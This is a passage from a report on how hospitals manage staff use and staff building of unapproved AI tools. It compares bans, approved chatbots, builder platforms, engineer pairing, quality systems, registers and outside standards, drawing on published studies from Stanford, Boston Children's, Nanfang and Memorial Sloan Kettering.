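Blocking web addresses is less effective at stopping staff from building AI tools than at stopping them from using chatbots. Netskope's *Threat Labs Report Healthcare 2026* (2026) explains that people reach OpenAI's chatbot at one web address while programs reach its models at another. A filter on the first address would not stop Tool A, the discharge letter script, which sends patients' notes straight to a model. In 63% of the healthcare organisations in Netskope's data, something was connecting to the address for programs. Much of this traffic presumably comes from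 approved software, but monitoring it could help a hospital find hidden tools. For example, a hospital should investigate if a ward computer contacts an AI company every time a patient goes home.

Tool B, the kidney dose calculator, would not appear in this traffic because it makes no network connections once the coding agent has finished building it. Blocking the agent's website the following week would not stop the calculator from working.

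Some hospitals combine a ban with an alternative. NYU Langone Health tells staff not to use public AI tools with clinical data, even if the data are de-identified. Staff can instead apply to use its private GPT platform, and must sign a data use agreement. The hospital also held a "prompt-a-thon" to interest staff in its private version of ChatGPT. *The First Generative AI Prompt-A-Thon in Healthcare* (Small, Malhotra and colleagues, 2024) calls the event a novel approach to engaging a workforce.

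### Approved AI systems

An approved system lets staff use a language model within the hospital's security and under contracts that cover patient data. Most of these systems are chatbots, so they can replace unapproved chatbots more directly than they can replace tools that staff build without approval. A nurse could ask an approved chatbot to write Tool B and then run the code on a ward computer, and the chatbot's logs would not record the tool's use.

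Boston Children's has published the most detailed account of who uses such a chatbot. *Utilization of a HIPAA-compliant large language model chatbot* (Rader, Rai and colleagues, 2026) covers its first 14 months, from December 2023 to January 2025. Of about 15,800 employees, 2,149 asked for access and 1,134 (about 7% of the workforce) used the chatbot at least once. The busiest fifth of users accounted for 69% of the text processed.

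Rader and colleagues asked people who had never used the chatbot, or had soon stopped, why. About half of the 142 who answered had not found time to explore it, and a fifth could not work out how to use it. Far fewer complained about the quality of its answers, and some already had another AI platform. The hospital set a monthly limit on how much text each person could process, and several wrote that they felt "stressed" or "worried" about reaching it. Such a limit could push heavy users back to personal accounts.

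Some applicants may have wanted to build tools. Of those who applied, 21.5% of the scientists but only 3.7% of the clinicians did so mainly for help with coding and data. The figures end just before the term "vibe coding" appeared, so the clinicians' share could well be higher now.

A hospital in Magdeburg runs an open model on its own server, so no patient data has to leave the hospital. *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model* (Grünig, Kriebel and colleagues, 2026) reports that 322 of the 1,484 staff in the target group had registered by the time of a user survey two months after the launch. Of the 91 who completed the survey, 44% said they saved at least half an hour a week. Twelve complained of false answers, such as invented references.

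Stanford's experience suggests that convenience matters a great deal. In January 2024 it launched a secure chatbot called SecureGPT, but staff had to copy text into it from the patient record, which limited its use. Stanford kept SecureGPT and also built ChatEHR, which opens inside the record and reads the patient's history directly. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,075 people completed the training video and used ChatEHR in its first three months, starting in September 2025. By July 2026 it had more than 3,400 active users, according to *ChatEHR*, a page by Shah Lab, the research group of one of the tool's developers.

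Approved tools can still give inaccurate answers. Shah and colleagues checked 719 of ChatEHR's summaries and found an average of 2.33 unsupported statements in each, of which 0.73 had no basis in the patient's record and 1.60 contradicted it. Half of the summaries contained at least two such statements. Stanford tells users in its training video to verify the output, but only about 5% of users send any feedback, so the hospital cannot rely on feedback to find errors.

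The savings are also uncertain. Stanford estimates them at $6 million in the first year. For the chat window, Shah and colleagues assumed that each of about 300 questions a day saves ten minutes, then multiplied that time by a physician's pay to get $2.2 million a year. If each question saves only five minutes, the estimate falls to $1.1 million.

A hospital can reduce the risk by restricting what staff may use AI for. Dana-Farber, a cancer institute in Boston, allowed staff to use its private chatbot for administration and research but prohibited it in direct clinical care. The rule is cautious, but it would leave the junior doctor who built Tool A with no approved AI tool for drafting letters.

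### Nanfang Hospital's platform for doctors who build

Nanfang Hospital in Guangzhou lets doctors build their own tools on a hospital platform. The Chinese technology outlet Leiphone describes the first results in *在南方医院，临床医生开始「造」AI工具* ("At Nanfang Hospital, clinicians begin to build AI tools"). The hospital signed an agreement with Huawei in April 2026. Doctors describe the clinical logic in ordinary language, upload reference material, and correct the prototype that the platform generates.

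Xie Di, a kidney specialist with no previous experience of building software, worked with colleagues to make a prototype in ten days. It is intended to help doctors recognise atypical haemolytic uraemic syndrome (aHUS), a rare disease in which tiny clots block small blood vessels. Up to a quarter of patients die in the acute phase. A drug can help if doctors act quickly, but the early signs may send one patient to a blood specialist and another to a kidney specialist, and neither specialist sees the full range of signs.

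The prototype divides the work among several AI agents:

1. One agent gathers blood results and other key findings.
2. Another checks whether the patient has a clotting disease of the small vessels, then rules out the other possible causes in turn.
3. A group of agents plays the part of eight specialists who question the conclusion.
4. If they disagree, an arbitration agent looks for missing data and compares the strength of the evidence. It then sets out the disagreement for a doctor to settle, and records the decision.

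Doctors can correct the system, but experts review and test each correction before it enters the shared knowledge base. This review is a good safeguard. The eight simulated specialists are a weaker one because agents that run on the same model could all make the same mistake. The team still hopes to connect the prototype to the hospital's record system, so it has not yet shown that the prototype can speed up diagnosis on the wards.

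Huo Zhifeng, an obstetrician at the same hospital, used the platform to build a less risky tool, which trains junior doctors to handle severe bleeding after childbirth. Many of them rarely see it. A teacher uploads a case without identifying details, and the tool drafts a scenario for the teacher to approve. During the exercise, the simulated patient gets worse if the trainees do nothing. Huo wrote the rules for this from clinical experience rather than leaving them to the AI. Afterwards the tool drafts a review in about four seconds, which used to take a teacher 15 to 20 minutes.

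Doctors in intensive care and the emergency department have already asked Huo to share the tool. On a common platform they could all use one version, whereas Tool B's users have separate copies that the nurse emailed to them. However, the evidence is a single news report based on interviews with enthusiastic builders, and its figures cover speed but not safety.

### Do approved tools reduce shadow AI?

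Hospital leaders and consultants often say that approved tools and clearer rules reduce shadow AI. Jessica Lamb, a partner at McKinsey, said in Healthcare Brew's *‘Shadow AI’ continues to lurk in healthcare settings* that it is "much less of a problem now" because most organisations have an approved language model and clearer rules, but she gave no figures.

Netskope reports that among its healthcare customers, use of personal AI accounts fell from 82% to 32% between December 2024 and December 2025, while use of employer-managed accounts rose from 12% to 56%. IT Brief New Zealand gives different figures from the same company: 43% of healthcare workers still use personal accounts, and use of managed accounts rose from 18% to 67%.

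Netskope's and IT Brief's figures probably describe the same data. Netskope also reports that the share of people who switch between personal and managed accounts rose from 5% to 10%. With this group included, Netskope's shares total 99% at the start and 98% at the end, so the 32% seems to cover people who use only personal accounts. Adding the 10% who use both gives 42%, which matches IT Brief's 43% apart from rounding. The same addition for managed accounts gives 66%, compared with IT Brief's 67%. It is therefore more accurate to say that personal use fell from about 87% to about 43%, which is still a large drop.

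These percentages also appear to cover only staff who use AI, since the groups add up to nearly everyone. If a hospital went from 1,000 AI users to 2,000 over the year, the share using personal accounts could fall from 87% to 43% while the number of people using them barely changed, from 870 to 860.

There is also no comparison group. Netskope sells software for controlling this traffic, so its customers may have blocked personal accounts in the same months they introduced managed ones. Some staff may have switched to their phones, where their employer might not detect their AI use. Separating these effects would require comparing hospitals that supplied tools with similar hospitals that did not.

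Only 7% of employees at Boston Children's tried the hospital's chatbot, which limits how much it could have reduced the use of unapproved tools. If 17% of staff had used such tools, as in the Wolters Kluwer survey, unapproved use would still have been about 10% even if everyone who tried the chatbot had been one of those users and had stopped completely. Rader and colleagues did not measure the use of consumer chatbots, so the real effect is unknown. They suggest that future studies assign access at random.

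Some people prefer unapproved tools even when approved ones are available. Wolters Kluwer (2026) reports that 23% of experienced providers who had used an unapproved tool said it worked better than the approved options. This is a small group, but a hospital that supplies a slow or outdated chatbot should not expect it to reduce unapproved use much.

Good approved tools probably reduce unapproved chatbot use. The evidence is a before-and-after comparison by a company with a product to sell, and it does not cover staff building their own tools. A doctor with an excellent approved chatbot may even build more tools, because the chatbot makes building them easier.

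### Pairing clinicians with engineers

Stanford's "automations" are a well-documented example of clinicians and engineers building together. An automation is a fixed set of instructions that a language model applies to a defined group of patients, for example to find those who might qualify for hospice care. Clinicians can try ideas in ChatEHR's chat window. A central team of engineers and data scientists then builds the automation, while clinicians refine the instructions and supply the correct answers used to test it.

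This process caught a poor tool before it spread. In one pilot, the team had a model draft a summary of each nursing shift, and six nurses checked the drafts for errors, omissions and possible harm. Only about one in eight was usable. In another pilot, on patient histories for an ear, nose and throat clinic, two-thirds of the drafts were usable. A lone builder who saw the second result might have assumed the same method would work for nursing summaries.

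The finished automations seem useful. One that looks for infections after surgery left staff with 40% fewer charts to review, according to Shah Lab. Another cut the referral backlog at a contact centre from five days to two. The team that built the tools reported these before-and-after figures, which measure time saved more than patient safety.

The weakness of this approach is that a central team can complete only a few projects. Stanford put seven automations into use in about a year and a half. Such a team has to choose the projects with the largest benefits, so most of the many small needs that Ong and colleagues describe would remain unmet.

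A part-time engineer inside a department might suit those needs better. *AI‐assisted software development for brachytherapy seed inventory management* cites a 2025 study in which such an engineer improved the efficiency of a medical physics department. But the paper adds that many departments cannot afford an engineer or compete with technology companies to hire one.

### The radioactive seed inventory

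The physics department at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York must account for every radioactive seed. Its old inventory program was hard to use, and only the program's author could realistically change it, so the physicists tried using an AI to do the engineering. One physicist with no web development experience replaced the program using Claude Code.

The team first wrote down eight requirements. The program had to follow each batch of seeds from delivery to implant or disposal, warn staff when a calibration was about to expire, and keep a log of changes that users could not edit. The physicist then built one feature at a time, in a cycle the team calls PREVF:

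1. **Plan.** The physicist describes a feature in ordinary language, and the agent writes a step-by-step plan without carrying it out.
2. **Review.** The physicist checks the plan for clinical mistakes, asks for corrections and approves it.
3. **Execute.** The agent writes the code and installs whatever it needs.
4. **Verify.** The physicist tries the feature by hand, as a user would.
5. **Feedback.** The physicist describes any fault or pastes in the error message, and the cycle begins again.

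If the agent could not repair a fault, the physicist went back to the last working version and tried a different instruction.

A basic prototype took about 15 minutes to build. The complete program met all eight requirements and took about 13 hours of work over nine days, 115 instructions and a $20-a-month subscription. Five staff members who knew both programs gave the old one a median usability score of 32.5 out of 100 and the new one 95. A score above 68 is better than average.

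The team also tested whether others could maintain the program without its builder, the problem the ward faced when Tool B's nurse left. Colleagues with little coding experience made four changes with the agent's help. Each change took under ten minutes and one or two instructions, and nobody had to read the code.

That result is encouraging and a little alarming, because one of the changes was to the equation for radioactive decay. The activity left in a seed is its initial activity × 0.5^(days ÷ half-life). For iodine-125, with a half-life of about 59 days, 70% is left after 30 days. If a colleague accidentally applied the 17-day half-life of palladium-103, which the department also uses, the program would show 29%. Both numbers look plausible, so a department that makes changes this easy also needs a rule about who checks them.

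PREVF also has a gap, because the physicist reviews the plan rather than the code, and the two can differ. A plan for Tool B might state that the program uses the patient's weight, while the code fills in 70 kg whenever the weight is missing. The physicist would find this only by leaving the weight box empty during the Verify step.

The team presents the work as one department's experience and does not claim that PREVF is a new method. Nobody has tracked the program's security or reliability over several years. The team warns against applying the results to software that calculates radiation doses. The study is good evidence that a careful physicist can build a usable, low-risk tool quickly. It does not test whether PREVF prevents errors, because nobody built the same program without PREVF for comparison.

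### Quality systems for in-house software

Duke University's radiation oncology department has a formal quality system that requires certain steps for every program, so that safety does not depend on one builder's habits. The seed inventory team recommends that other departments write their own guidelines on when a tool needs formal quality checks.

Stanford reports checking its automations after launch. The team keeps a set of real cases with answers that clinicians have agreed on. When a company updates or retires a language model, the team reruns the cases before deciding whether to switch. Tool A needs this kind of retest. The team also refetches some patients' records from time to time and compares them with the stored copies, which can reveal a broken data connection or a change in how staff document care.

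Clinicians' verdicts on new patients also go into the test set. In the hospice automation, clinicians agreed in 81% of their feedback that the patient might be suitable. Adding these verdicts helps keep the test cases current, but clinicians mostly judge patients the tool has flagged, so they would be less likely to notice a suitable patient it missed. Tool C has the same weakness with unflagged blood samples.

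Even Stanford has no performance figures for some automations because the team launched them before it collected feedback consistently. More than 7,500 runs produced few technical errors, but a run can finish without a technical error and still give a wrong answer.

Smaller departments could start with a lighter approach. In an article for Chief Healthcare Executive, the resident physicians Henry Bair and Mak Djulbegovic propose three checks for any workflow that could affect patient care. The builder first tests the workflow on cases with known answers. The workflow must also show its intermediate results, not only the final one, and save enough of its code, instructions and data for someone else to run it again. The second check would suit Tool B well, because if the screen showed "weight used: 70 kg" above the dose, a nurse looking at a 45 kg patient would have a good chance of noticing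 the error.

A quality system's main weakness is that it covers only the tools people submit. The published descriptions come from departments with specialist staff and show that such systems are workable there. To show that the systems prevent harm, a department would have to count the faults found in review and those found later, ideally starting before it introduced the system. The VA's experience with VistA, where weak testing let many faults through, suggests that the checks matter.

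### Registers, amnesties and quick reviews

Boston Children's comes close to keeping a register. It has a committee, which includes clinicians and representatives from IT, legal, finance and compliance, that catalogues AI projects, assesses their risks and looks for duplicates, according to *The Hard Part Isn’t Vibe Coding* from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. John Brownstein, who described the committee there, said the worst case is when a clinician has nearly finished a tool and then has to ask for forgiveness or favours to get it into use.

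Staff will not declare a tool if they expect to be punished for it. Mount Sinai, a New York health system, does not use penalties to discourage shadow AI, its chief AI officer Girish Nadkarni said in TechTarget's *Mitigating shadow AI use among clinicians as demand grows*. It offers Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini through the normal staff login, and staff can send questions to an email address or a "digital concierge". This comes close to a permanent amnesty, although Nadkarni was talking mainly about using AI products rather than building them. The article gives no figures on whether unapproved use has fallen.

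A hospital offering an amnesty to builders would need to make a clear promise. It might announce that nobody who declares a tool within 60 days will be disciplined for having built it, and that the tool can stay in use during review unless it poses an immediate danger. If a declared tool has exposed patient data, the legal duty to notify patients would still apply.

The speed of review also matters. Telecare Aware's *The most aggressive AI adoption in healthcare is happening off the books*, an opinion piece, recommends giving staff a decision in "days, not weeks". That seems realistic for Tool B, which has a known formula and a short list of test cases. Tool C would still need months of testing, so a quick first decision might be to allow a silent trial.

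A hospital can estimate how complete its register is by searching for tools by a second method. Suppose the register lists 30 tools. The security team searches a sample of ward computers and network logs and finds 20, of which eight are on the register. The register seems to cover about 40% of the tools in use, so the total would be about 75 (30 ÷ 0.4). The true total is probably higher, because tools that staff hide from the register are also likely to be harder for the security team to find. Repeating the exercise a year later would show whether an amnesty had worked.

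### Outside standards and reporting

The guidance that the Joint Commission and CHAI issued in September 2025 lists common duties for hospitals, including a governance structure, staff training and continued monitoring. It can help a safety officer persuade a hospital's board to fund them. But the guidance is expert opinion, and it will be hard to tell from a later certification scheme whether it works. The hospitals that apply first will tend to have strong oversight already, so a simple comparison with other hospitals would overstate the scheme's benefit.

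The guidance also encourages hospitals to report AI safety problems confidentially to outside organisations. Taylor (2026), in *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*, reports that ECRI, a US patient safety organisation, now accepts reports of AI-related risks from healthcare providers. This could be particularly useful for staff-built tools because coding agents may make similar mistakes for many builders. A reporting network could notice that several hospitals have found the same silent default in different calculators, but only if someone recognises the error and is willing to admit where the tool came from.

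### What a small practice can afford

A practice with a few doctors and no IT department cannot copy Stanford, which has its own team of engineers and data scientists. It would also struggle to copy Magdeburg, where the model runs on a server with 2.3 terabytes of memory and a specialised AI processor. It could adopt most of the simpler measures. The costs in this table are rough judgements, not published prices.

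| Approach | Best evidence so far | Likely cost to a small practice |
|---|---|---|
| Ban or network block | Reports from single sites | Little for a written rule; some outside help to set up a filter |
| Approved chatbot | Before-and-after figures from Netskope's customers, with no comparison group | A business subscription for each user, with a contract that covers patient data |
| Hospital platform for building | A news report on one hospital | Too much to create alone; the practice would have to rent one |
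| Pairing with an engineer | Before-and-after figures from Stanford's own team | A few hours of a freelance engineer's time for each tool |
| Formal quality system | Descriptions from single sites | Mostly staff time to write requirements and test cases |
| Register, amnesty and quick review | Mostly opinion | A shared spreadsheet and a regular question at staff meetings |
| Outside standards | Expert opinion | Time to read and adapt them; more for certification |

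The $20 consumer subscription used for the seed inventory would be a false economy for a tool that handles patient data, because consumer accounts usually lack the necessary contract. A practice could still use one to build the tool with made-up patients, then pay an engineer to inspect it before entering any real ones. At the Swiss practice whose records Brunner could open, such an inspection would have taken about half an hour.
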